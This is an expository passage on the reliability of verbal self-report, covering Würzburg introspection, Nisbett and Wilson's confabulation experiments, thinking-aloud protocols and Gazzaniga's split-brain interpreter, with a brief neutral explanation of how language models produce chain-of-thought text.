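# The limits of verbal self-report: confabulation, the split-brain interpreter and thinking aloud

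## Kinds of verbal report, and why psychology came to distrust them

A verbal report is anything a person says about their own thinking, during a task or after it, such as muttering over a crossword or answering "How did you solve that?" Psychologists have collected such reports since Wilhelm Wundt founded his laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, and have disagreed about their value for almost as long. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people mostly infer the causes of their own behaviour from general beliefs about what causes what. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered that speech produced during a task is sound evidence if the experimenter collects it properly. Other researchers hold that people have partial but real access to how they make their choices.

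### What an answer can be

Suppose a woman multiplies 18 by 25 in her head and gets 450. If she says her thoughts as they occur, without explaining or justifying them, she is thinking aloud. A listener might hear "four of them, a hundred... sixteen, four hundred... two more, four fifty". If she works in silence and afterwards says "I did sixteen of them first and added two", she is giving a retrospective report, an account of her thinking from memory. If she says "I go by twenty-fives because I used to work a till", she is explaining her reasons. The explanation may well be true, but she need not have thought about tills during the sum, and a friend who knew her history could have made the same guess.

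The kind of report an experimenter gets depends on what he or she asks for. *Introspection in Problem Solving* (Jäkel and Schreiber, 2013) describes how researchers who want thinking aloud train people to say whatever comes to mind, however incoherent, and then interrupt as little as possible. People asked to explain their thoughts also have to watch them, reflect on them and put them into an order that somebody else can follow.

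Retrospective reports depend a good deal on when the question is asked and how general it is. Many experimenters wait until the end of a long session and then ask something like "How did you do these tasks?" Ericsson and Simon point out that by then the person remembers little about any single trial, and that steps that were deliberate at the start have become automatic and left less to remember. The person is likely to piece together an answer from whatever they happen to recall. Ericsson and Simon add that, for many activities, people may not have direct access to their motives, or any access at all.

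Introspection means knowledge of one's own mental states or processes that does not rest only on evidence an outsider could have. Titchener (1912), in *The Schema of Introspection*, was already complaining that psychologists used the word for too many different things. A verbal report is just the words a person produces, which may or may not come from introspection. In the case of the till, they could easily have come from something else.

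The distinction between the products of thought and the process that yields them recurs throughout the dispute. The psychologist George Miller illustrated it in 1962 with an example that Nisbett and Wilson repeat. People asked for their mother's maiden name recall it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came. The name is the product of a search through memory, a process they can't report. Images, feelings and halfway results can also be products. The woman doing the sum can say that she reached four hundred, but not how she knew that four twenty-fives make a hundred. A transcript of thinking aloud is therefore mostly a series of intermediate products, from which the researcher has to infer the process.

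Miller concluded that the result of thinking appears spontaneously in consciousness, but the process never does. Nisbett and Wilson ended up close to that view, but noticed that Miller and the others who held it were extrapolating from research on perception and memory, and cited no data about judgement or choice. They also noticed that people who can't say how they retrieved a name will talk fluently about why they like somebody or why they took a job. Either people have better access to their reasons than to their memory searches, or their fluent explanations come from another source.

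### Trained observers and the quarrel over imageless thought

Doubts about self-observation are older than laboratory psychology. The French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that attending to an experience destroys it. Someone who turns from looking at a horse to examining the experience of seeing it no longer attends to the horse in the same way, so the experience has changed. John Stuart Mill replied in 1865 that one can look back a moment later, while the memory is fresh, but a report made this way depends on memory. Spener, in *Introspecting in the Twentieth Century*, shows how much of the later argument grew out of this exchange.

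Wundt took Comte's objection seriously. He compared psychologists who deliberately observed their own minds to Baron Munchhausen, who pulled himself out of a bog by his own hair. But he thought that people notice their experiences in passing, and he designed experiments to make use of this. His apparatus reliably reproduced a simple sensation, and the observer responded with a simple judgement or a movement. According to Spener, Wundt avoided long descriptions of experience altogether and left thought and emotion to other methods, because no stimulus produces them dependably enough. His observers were highly trained and knew the purpose of each experiment. The laboratory mostly recorded timings and judgements about stimuli.

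Two of Wundt's students, Edward Titchener at Cornell University and Oswald Külpe at Würzburg in Germany, dropped these restrictions and accepted full descriptions of experience as scientific data. Külpe's group set out to study thinking itself. In a Würzburg session, the observer carried out a task and immediately afterwards described the course of his thoughts. The experimenter then questioned him until the record was as complete and unambiguous as they could make it. Narziss Ach, a member of the group, remarked that the experimenter played a larger part in this procedure than in any other psychological method. He knew that his questions might suggest ideas to the observer, and tried to reduce this risk.

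The Würzburg observers sometimes described thought without images. They were aware of understanding or judging something, yet found no mental picture, inner sound or bodily feeling that carried it. Titchener, who believed that all conscious experience consists of sensory elements, replied that introspection showed no such thought. He argued that the observers had either mistaken a compound of sensations for something simple or let their theory influence what they found. The observers stood by their reports.

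It is hard to see what could have settled the dispute, because only the observer could check whether an image had been present, and more sessions just added more of the same disputed testimony. Karl Bühler of the Würzburg group conceded that introspective claims would need objective confirmation. The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte, who had used the method himself, objected in 1907 that an observer's failure to recall an image does not show that there was none, and he gave up the method for several years. Wolfgang Köhler, one of the Gestalt psychologists who came to prominence soon afterwards, raised a problem for Titchener's side. He said that he often found the same sensations when he followed the analytic procedure, but saw no reason to think them truer than ordinary experience. Looking for elements may help to create them. Spener suggests that both camps carried on despite such worries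 because the philosophy of science of the day held that theories must rest on what experience gives directly, and so took access to experience for granted.

In America the attack came from Watson, who studied animals. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), he complained that when physicists cannot repeat a result they suspect the apparatus, whereas psychologists blame the observer's untrained introspection. By his account, they thought an observer was introspecting poorly if he could not find the expected number of degrees of clearness in attention, or if a feeling seemed clear to him, because feelings were supposed never to be clear. Watson predicted that psychologists who kept the method would still be arguing two hundred years later about whether sounds have the quality of extension. He wanted them to stop referring to consciousness and aim to predict and control behaviour.

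Costall (2006), in *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, argues that the story textbooks often tell, in which a science built on introspection collapsed at this point, is largely a myth that behaviourists found convenient. Experiments on reaction time, memory and the senses were well established before 1913, the elaborate introspection of Würzburg and Cornell was a recent development, and introspective methods stayed in use afterwards. Costall also denies that disagreement alone discredits a method, since observers disagree in every science and people's experiences may really differ. That seems right, but the imageless-thought dispute was still damaging because neither side could name an observation, independent of the reports, that would show its own view to be wrong.

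Psychologists came to use verbal reports as a source of ideas and looked elsewhere for evidence. Karl Lashley wrote in 1923 that introspection might make a first survey, but that "the chain and transit of objective measurement" must follow (a chain and a transit are surveying instruments). Psychologists did not apply this standard consistently. As Ericsson and Simon observe, they counted a participant's "yes" when a figure fitted a rule as hard data, but treated his statement of which rule he was trying out as mere introspection.

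### Spoken protocols return

Watson (1920), who had done most to discredit introspection, recommended thinking aloud as a better way to study thought in *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?* In his example, a colleague staying in the same apartment house found a shallow, curved nickel pan on an adjustable stand near a sink and did not know what it was for. Watson asked him to think the problem out aloud. The colleague said it looked like an invalid's table but would never hold a tray of dishes. He wondered whether the landlord was a failed inventor, but rejected the idea because the landlord was a bank porter with hands far too big for the work. On the second evening he learned that the landlord's wife was a hairdresser. The next morning he wondered whether the pan was for washing a baby, remembered that there was no baby, and then realized that the curve would fit a person's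 neck and the pan was for washing hair.

Watson compared the false starts and returns to those of a rat in a maze. He did not need to suppose that his colleague was observing his own mind, because speech is behaviour that anyone in the room can hear. The record is informal, and Watson admits to leaving out many of the false starts. The colleague mentions the neck first and the hairdresser second, and it is unclear from his words whether the previous evening's hint gave him the idea or only confirmed it.

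The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker used thinking aloud in his studies of problem solving, which appeared in English in 1945, and distinguished it from introspection. He acknowledged that a protocol, the written record of what the person said, is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A person's failure to mention a step is no evidence that the step did not happen, a point Michotte had made against Würzburg.

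Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took the method furthest, in *Human Problem Solving* (1972). They recorded people talking their way through logic problems, chess positions and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and they wrote computer programs meant to go through the same steps. One chapter analyses one person's protocol from a single problem. This approach gave them a kind of check that the Würzburg laboratory had lacked. They could test whether a chess move was legal, whether a digit fitted the puzzle, and whether a program built on a theory of the person's thinking produced the reported sequence. A good match still leaves open what the person did without saying so. The work was also very laborious, and Jäkel and Schreiber note that by 2013 hardly anyone was still deriving step-by-step simulations from protocols.

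### Veridicality, reactivity and confabulation

Psychologists have separate words for the different ways a report can go wrong. Veridicality is the degree to which a report matches the process it describes, without omissions or inventions. The woman who took sixteen twenty-fives and added two more might say afterwards that she multiplied 18 by 20 and 18 by 5 and added the results, as her school taught her. That method also gives 450, but she didn't use it, so her report is not veridical even though her answer is correct. If she had said only "I split up the eighteen", her report would have been accurate but incomplete.

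Reactivity is a change in thinking or performance that comes from having to report on it. An experiment can test this version of Comte's worry by giving two groups the same problems, having one group talk, and comparing the results. According to studies that Jäkel and Schreiber discuss, people who have to explain their reasoning to the experimenter usually solve problems better than people who work in silence. Their explanations might accurately describe the thinking that took place, but would still be a poor guide to how the same people think when they don't have to explain their reasoning.

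Confabulation is a false or ungrounded account that a person gives sincerely. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, describes a possible case from a 1970 experiment by Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett. They gave people with insomnia a dummy pill and said that it would cause a rapid heartbeat and irregular breathing. The idea was that people who could blame a pill for these symptoms would worry about them less. The participants reported falling asleep faster on nights when they took it. When asked why, none of them credited the pill. They gave other explanations that were plausible but, according to the experimenters, wrong. The example depends on the experimenters being right, because calling an explanation a confabulation requires knowing the real cause. An ungrounded explanation can also happen to be true if the speaker guesses well.

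### How a language model produces text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce text that reads like an account of thinking. They generate it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the model converts the text so far into lists of numbers and puts them through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers at each stage are called activations, and they make up the model's internal state while it processes the text. The model uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A chain of thought is text of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. These steps can change the answer because they become part of the input for each later token. Some of the computation in the activations never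 appears as words. When a user asks afterwards how the model reached its answer, the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text.

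## The case that people infer the causes of their own behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones to find out where people's fluent explanations of their own behaviour come from. They concluded that people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus, such as a word or the presence of a stranger, affected a judgement or choice, and sometimes don't notice the stimulus, their response to it, or that any mental process has taken place. They also concluded that when people name a cause, they may be applying a theory about what generally causes what, rather than remembering what went on in their minds. Their third conclusion was that when people name the right cause, it is because the theory happens to fit the case. This is the boldest of the three claims, since a correct answer sounds the same whether the speaker observed the cause or guessed it.

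### Judging what is plausible

On this account, someone who explains his own behaviour is judging how plausible it is that one thing led to another, much as he would for a stranger. Nisbett and Wilson call the theories he relies on a priori, meaning that he held them beforehand or could have worked them out without the experience. Some are explicit cultural rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Others are assumptions people absorb growing up, such as that flowers please whoever receives them. People may also notice regularities in their own behaviour, as when a golfer sees that he is grouchy whenever he takes more than a hundred strokes. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people pick up many such regularities accurately, because experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman had found that people overlook strong regularities they don't expect and see expected ones that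 aren't there. People who have no rule or regularity to apply can look for a cause whose meaning resembles that of the effect.

Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked only that his six worst enemies were absent. An outsider might not be able to make that check, but making it doesn't involve observing what caused his enjoyment.

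The theory predicts that people will be right when the real cause comes easily to mind, seems a plausible cause of what happened, and has few plausible alternatives. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. The theory also predicts that people will do worse as time passes and they forget what was in front of them. They should also overlook causes that seem too trivial, such as the order in which they saw things, and events that failed to happen, such as a greeting that never came. Insomniacs in the Storms and Nisbett study tended to blame their sleeplessness on stress or chronic anxiety rather than on overheated rooms or irregular hours.

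Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers seem to be a problem for the theory, because in almost all the studies Nisbett and Wilson knew of, their accounts of how they weighed evidence matched their actual judgements at least to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these professionals learn explicit rules for weighing evidence and may just be repeating them. A fair test would also ask a stockbroker how his neighbour weighs the same evidence, and see whether his account of himself predicts his own judgements any better than his account of the neighbour does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made a similar comparison, between participants and outsiders, and found no advantage for the participants.

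Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about themselves that outsiders don't, including what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. They think this knowledge helps make it seem that people can also observe their own mental processes. An acquaintance of theirs, challenged to explain how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, said he knew exactly how he had done it. He had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same. But he had only reported an earlier result of the search, and he still couldn't explain how he had come up with his uncle's name.

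### Influences that people missed

Some of the evidence came from answers that social psychologists had collected but never published. Many experiments of the 1950s and 1960s had changed people's behaviour by giving them weak reasons for doing something unpleasant, or by misleading them about the source of their feelings. Nisbett and Wilson found only one published report of what participants said about their thinking, so they wrote to two leading researchers, Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo. Both had questioned their participants, who described nothing like the process in the researchers' theories. Zimbardo had persuaded people to eat a grasshopper, and a typical explanation was that eating it had been no big deal.

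Nisbett had seen the same thing in a 1966 experiment with Stanley Schachter. Participants took electric shocks of increasing strength, some of them after swallowing a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling. Those who could blame the pill for these symptoms tolerated four times as much current. Only 3 of the 12 participants whom the experimenters interviewed said that they had connected their symptoms with the pill. A typical participant suggested that he might have got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. When the experimenter described the hypothesis, participants usually found it interesting and said that other people had probably reasoned that way. Although the experimenters could have been mistaken about the reasoning, what participants heard about the pill must have affected them somehow, because the groups differed in what they heard. Most participants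 gave the pill no role in their explanations.

Other people failed to notice that they had changed their minds. In a 1973 study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high-school students discussed school busing for racial integration in groups whose members shared a view, apart from a confederate of the experimenters who argued persistently against it. Most students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered opposing busing all along, and none of the participants said the discussion had changed their position.

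In a 1931 experiment on problem solving, Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory strewn with poles, clamps and pliers, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Without help, most could not think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it. After several minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords in motion. The person typically made a pendulum within 45 seconds.

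Maier immediately asked how the idea had come. People said that it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left. A professor of psychology described thinking about swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and only after persistent questioning. Even these people may have been guessing. Maier had found that a second hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help anyone solve the problem. He showed some people this hint before the useful one. They all said that the twirling weight had helped, and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

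A weight on a string looks more like the solution than a swaying cord does, so Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people would mistakenly credit the weight. Twirling the weight was useless by itself, but it might have made the later hint easier to use. That would not explain why people denied that the swinging cord had influenced them.

Nisbett and Wilson worried that the older evidence was too narrow. Maier had used a single spatial problem, which may be hard to put into words, and many of the social experiments relied on deception. So they ran a series of small studies of everyday judgements, making sure that people knew about both the stimulus and their own response. In one, 81 male psychology students memorized pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make them more likely to answer "Tide"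 when asked to name a detergent. All eight of the word-pair cues they tested made the target answer more common, with the average rising from 10% to 20%.

Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly about the word pairs, about a third said that these had probably had an effect. To check such answers, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students each cue had influenced by subtracting the number who gave the target word without the cue from the number who gave it with the cue. They then divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate. The resulting "awareness ratios" ranged from 0 to 244%. At 244%, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the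 cue had probably affected. Even a ratio of 100% would not have shown that the students who reported an influence were the ones the cue had affected.

The stockings study began as a failed attempt to influence shoppers with the smell of garments. Under the guise of a consumer survey, the experimenters asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. In another study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the right. No one mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied, usually with a worried glance, that it had mattered.

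Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, describe an experiment in which people appeared to get cause and effect the wrong way round. They showed 118 students one of two versions of a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology teacher who spoke English with a strong accent. In one he was friendly and respected his students. In the other he was cold, and said that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust them to do the reading. Students who saw the friendly version liked him much better, rating him 5.48 on average against 3.18 on an eight-point scale. Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half the first group liked his accent, and the great majority of the second group disliked it.

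The experimenters asked 34 students whether their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings, and most said no. They asked another 56 whether his features had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. One woman insisted she had judged his appearance before he began to speak.

He might have smiled more when he was being friendly, so the experimenters showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost equally in both versions. This control could not test whether he had softened his accent. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that the students who saw the cold version may have been partly right. If the man's features were unattractive, they could have lowered everyone's opinion of him, and the students who saw the friendly version were the ones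 who failed to notice this effect. In either case, the students did not recognize how much their general opinion of him had affected their view of his face.

### Influences that people imagined

People also attributed their reactions to things that had made no difference. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby in the bath. Some read the original, and others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without either. All four groups found the scene about equally moving. Omitting either passage changed the average rating by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

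The experimenters then asked how each passage had affected the scene's impact. Of those who had read about the crib, 86% said it had made the scene more powerful. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had had an effect, and most of these thought it had added to the impact. Opposite effects on different readers, hidden by the average, can't explain the result for the crib, because nearly everyone said it had affected them in the same direction. Readers whose version lacked the passages predicted nearly the same effects as the others reported, so someone could have guessed most of what was in the reports without reading the passages in place.

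In a study with a similar result, 90 students watched a documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities, some with a power saw running in the corridor and others with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance detectably affected their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who saw the blurred picture said the same about the poor focus. Nisbett and Wilson call these reports the only reasonably accurate set in their studies.

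In another experiment, 60 students estimated how people would behave on average in three psychology experiments, and some first learned how one person had behaved. Those students said they had relied moderately on this information every time, but it had strongly influenced their estimates in some cases and not at all in others.

### The limits that Nisbett and Wilson admit

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. The studies therefore can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. However, most of the stimuli that Nisbett and Wilson expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence people. They concluded that their own predictions had been no better than the participants' reports.

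They also acknowledge that a stimulus may have been necessary for a response without being sufficient. A student who said "Tide" might have needed both the memorized words and a mother who used the brand. If he mentioned only his mother, his explanation would be correct but incomplete, and he might even be right that she mattered more. This possibility weakens the case against many individual answers, but it doesn't explain why hardly anyone mentioned the words unprompted.

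The experimenters' questions may have shaped some of the answers. Asking how a passage affected a reader suggests that it did, and some shoppers may have denied the influence of position because they didn't want to look foolish. The studies also don't show that people could never report such influences accurately. Nisbett and Wilson write that an experimenter would have to interrupt the process as it happened, tell people in advance to watch their thoughts, or coach them in introspection to show that. They thought such procedures had little to do with everyday life. Ericsson and Simon's reply draws on the related point that nearly all of these reports came after the event.

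### What the stockings show

Psychologists and philosophers still argue about the stocking study, partly because the position effect is less dependable than the study's fame suggests. Wilson and Nisbett (1978) gave a fuller account in *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior*. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reports that this account put the shares of shoppers choosing each position, from left to right, at 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, or about 6, 9, 16 and 21 of the 52 shoppers. If position made no difference, a spread at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seventy.

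Later results differ on which position people prefer. Nakajima and colleagues mention one replication with mixed results and another, using athletic socks, that found a preference for the right only when people were short of time. In *Preferring the One in the Middle*, Rodway, Schepman and Lambert (2012) offered people five identical pairs of socks in a vertical line, and people favoured the centre pair. In *Nudge to nobesity II*, Dayan and Bar-Hillel (2011) list the stocking result as one of only three exceptions they knew of to a general preference for the middle, but in their own experiments diners preferred dishes at the top or bottom of a menu section.

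Nakajima and colleagues found a preference for the right in Japan. When supermarkets stocked the same product in four adjacent rows, shoppers took 127 items from the left-most row and 143, 165 and 181 from the others. The researchers were trying to repeat a 1995 study in Californian supermarkets, which had found that shoppers favoured the middle. They suspect that the hand people use matters. In an earlier experiment in a mock shop, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm led people to pick up goods with the other. Right-hand users took 62% of their items from the right-most row, and left-hand users took 63% from the left-most. Position can therefore have a large effect on what people take, but the direction varies. Neither of the two Japanese field studies asked shoppers for their reasons, so they tested only the first half of Nisbett and Wilson's finding, that position affects choice.

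The main objection to the study starts from the premise that the effect was real. Newell and Shanks develop it in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), crediting Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. The shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose that a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new one unless it is worse. Since the pairs are identical, she will end up choosing the one on the right. She has judged the stockings by quality, and their position has affected only the order in which she looked at them. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. They conclude that the shoppers were right to name quality as their reason and right to deny that position had influenced them.

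Nisbett and Wilson had already suggested that people hold off choosing early garments in favour of later ones, so the two sides largely agree about what may have happened. But the comparison rule can't be the whole explanation. If everyone had followed it and seen that the pairs were identical, all 52 would have chosen the right-most pair, but only about 21 did. The others must have seen differences that weren't there or chosen in some other way. Newell and Shanks point out that Nisbett and Wilson never asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence. Without those answers, we can't tell how well the shoppers knew their own method.

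*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related philosophical point, that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes that act on it. A shopper might know that she was comparing quality without knowing what decided the comparison. That seems right, and it makes the study poor evidence that people can't observe their own deliberation. But it doesn't make the shoppers' denials correct. The interviewer asked whether position had affected the choice, and it had, at least indirectly, for any shopper who would have named a different pair if the experimenters had reversed the row. An even split would have put 13 shoppers at each pair, and at least 11 choices would have to change to produce the actual result. The other 41 shoppers may have been right to say that position made no difference to them.

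This defence works for people who overlook an indirect cause. It works much less well for the readers of *Rabbit, Run* or the people who saw Maier's twirling weight, because they named a direct influence that apparently had no effect. Their mistakes are better evidence than the stocking study that people work out their reasons from what seems plausible.

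## The case from split-brain patients: the left-hemisphere interpreter

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups to estimate how many people a word or a position had influenced, but they could not tell what had influenced any one person. Michael Gazzaniga was able to do this with a handful of epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. He prompted an action through one half and then asked about it through the other, which had no information about the prompt. The patients tended to have an explanation ready, but it was wrong. Gazzaniga attributed this to what he called the interpreter, a process in the left half of the brain that makes up explanations for the person's own behaviour and feelings.

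### Reaching one half of the brain

The brain's two halves, or hemispheres, exchange information mainly through a thick bundle of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum. Epileptic seizures can spread from one hemisphere to the other. According to Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*, William Van Wagenen, a neurosurgeon in Rochester, New York, noticed that a patient's severe seizures eased after a tumour grew in the patient's corpus callosum. In 1940 he became the first surgeon to cut the bundle on purpose. Surgeons still do this when nothing else controls the seizures, but better drugs have made the operation rare.

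Most patients seem much the same after the operation, to themselves and to other people. A few have startling problems early on. MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* describes a woman called Karen whose left hand undressed her against her will and slapped her. Such symptoms tend to fade. Before the 1960s many researchers thought the operation had no effect on the mind, and Karl Lashley joked that the corpus callosum was there to keep the hemispheres from sagging.

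Gazzaniga and his teacher Roger Sperry found the effects by using the way the eyes connect to the brain. The right hemisphere receives signals from both eyes about whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at, and the left hemisphere receives signals about whatever lies to the right. In most people the corpus callosum then passes the information between the hemispheres. In the usual method, described in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* (2000) by Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga, the patient stares at a cross in the middle of a screen while a word or picture appears to one side for about 150 milliseconds, too short a time for the eyes to turn towards it. Some laboratories later used eye-tracking equipment that moves the image with the eyes, so that it can stay up longer.

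Each hemisphere controls the fine movements of the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. A split-brain patient can therefore name a picture that appears on the right. If it appears on the left, he usually says he saw nothing, yet he can point to a matching object with his left hand. Touch works similarly. In Fernandez's *New findings in split-brain science* (2025), the psychologist Michael Miller gives the example of a patient holding a comb in his left hand with his eyes closed. He can't say what it is, but if someone tells him to use it, he runs it through his hair.

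*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes two famous demonstrations with a patient called Joe. In the first, the word "Texas" appeared on his left and his left hand drew a cowboy hat, but his remarks showed that he had no insight into why. In the second, experimenters flashed a digit on his left and taught him to guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to signal higher or lower, until he said the right number. It looks as if one half of his brain was questioning the other. De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe might instead have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it.

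### The claw, the shovel and the command to stand

In the late 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient called P.S. They simultaneously flashed a picture of a chicken claw on the right, which reached only his left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left, which reached only his right hemisphere. P.S. then looked at a set of smaller pictures and pointed with each hand to the one that went best with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, and both choices were correct.

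When the experimenter asked P.S. why, he replied that this was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed" (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014, *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*).

P.S. spoke from his left hemisphere, which had information about the claw and could also see the cards and where both hands were pointing, but had no information about the snow. A stranger who had seen only the claw and the two chosen cards might have come up with the same story. Nisbett and Wilson thought people generally explain their own behavior in this way, as an outside observer would. In this case, the experimenter had chosen the real cause and knew that it had not reached the speaking hemisphere.

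P.S.'s reply is a little less clear than it looks. People do use shovels to clean out chicken sheds, and he did not quite say that he had been thinking of a shed when he pointed. He may have thought the question was how the pictures fitted together.

Another test avoids this problem. P.S. could read with his right hemisphere, so experimenters could flash a written command on his left. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, report that when the command was "stand up", he stood, and when the experimenter asked why, he said that he had needed to stretch. Marinsek and colleagues describe a patient who stood up on command and insisted that he was thirsty and wanted a drink. Both answers attribute the action to a feeling or a wish, but its cause was the command on the screen. Standing up could conceivably have made P.S. aware of some stiffness, but that would not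 explain why he stood up at the moment the command appeared.

### What the interpreter is supposed to do

Gazzaniga holds that the brain consists of many specialised systems, most of which work without any contact with speech, and that these systems produce actions, moods and impulses. The interpreter fits whatever results it can access into a single story. In BrainFacts' *Splitting the Human Brain In Two*, he says that "we're constantly explaining ourselves to ourselves". He thinks this habit is useful, because people who have asked why something happened can deal with it better the next time. He also thinks it makes people feel that they have one mind. He applies the theory to people with intact brains too, but that requires other kinds of evidence, such as the choice-blindness experiments in which people defend choices they never made.

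The interpreter theory makes two claims. The first is that people can explain an action fluently, and believe the explanation, when they have no information about its cause. The replies of P.S. are direct evidence for this. The second is that a particular process in the left hemisphere produces these explanations. Asking patients for their reasons can't establish the second claim, because the right hemisphere usually can't speak. We would hear explanations only from the left even if both hemispheres were equally inclined to produce them.

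The interpreter also doesn't fill every gap. When a picture appears on the left, patients say they saw nothing rather than invent one. They explain things they can observe, such as where their own hand is pointing.

### Tests that do not depend on speech

To compare the hemispheres fairly, researchers need tasks that a patient can do by pointing or pressing a button. George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga published the best known of these in 2000, in *The Left Hemisphere's Role in Hypothesis Formation*. On each trial, the patient guesses whether a light will appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. The order is random, but the light appears more often in one position.

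Suppose the light appears at the top 75% of the time. People tend to match this frequency, guessing "top" on about three quarters of the trials and "bottom" on the rest. Because the light's position is random, their guesses are independent of where it appears. Correct "top" guesses make up 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of trials and correct "bottom" guesses 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%, for a total score of 62.5%. If they guessed "top" every time, they would score 75%. In general, when the more common position comes up with probability *p*, matching scores *p*² + (1 − *p*)² and always choosing the common position scores *p*, which is higher whenever *p* is more than a half and less than one.

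Gazzaniga (Scientific American, 2002) describes the task with the light appearing at the top 80% of the time, so matching that frequency gives 68% correct guesses and always guessing "top" gives 80%. He says that rats usually learn to press only the top button, and that the right hemispheres of split-brain patients did the same but the left hemispheres did not. People who match usually believe there is a pattern they can find. When the experimenters asked patients why they were trying to work out the sequence, the patients always had a theory.

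This result is based on a score for each hemisphere rather than a memorable quotation, and it fits the idea that the left hemisphere looks for order where there is none. But the score alone can't show that anyone was testing a theory, since a person could get 62.5% by varying their guesses out of boredom. Participants also don't have to explain anything they have done. The result therefore supports only part of Gazzaniga's argument, the claim that the left hemisphere goes beyond its evidence.

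Marinsek and colleagues review several other experiments of this kind. Gazzaniga and Charlotte Smylie showed one hemisphere a pair of pictures, such as a match and a log, and asked the patient to point to the result of combining them. The choices included a bonfire, a woodpile and a lit cigarette. Only the left hemisphere could do this, although both hemispheres knew many words. The result was the same when words replaced the pictures. In a memory experiment, Elizabeth Phelps and Gazzaniga showed patients scenes that shared a theme. The patients later wrongly recognized new scenes that fitted the theme when tested through the left hemisphere, but were more accurate when tested through the right.

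These errors resemble the chicken-shed explanation in that the patient supplied something plausible that had not been there. But they concern objects and scenes, so we are inferring that the same process also produces people's accounts of their own actions. The inference seems reasonable, but the experiments that measured these errors are mostly not the ones in which patients gave reasons for what they did.

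### How much the exchanges can bear

Researchers have tested only about ten split-brain patients thoroughly. All of them had severe epilepsy, and their brains may have been unusual before surgery. Following the written commands also required a right hemisphere that could read, which most people don't have. Gazzaniga says that his first three patients were exceptional, and that most right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language. One patient, J.W., began 13 years after surgery to speak from his right hemisphere as well.

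One patient is enough to show that a person can sincerely give a reason that played no part in what he did. But we can't conclude from ten unusual patients that everyone's left hemisphere does this constantly.

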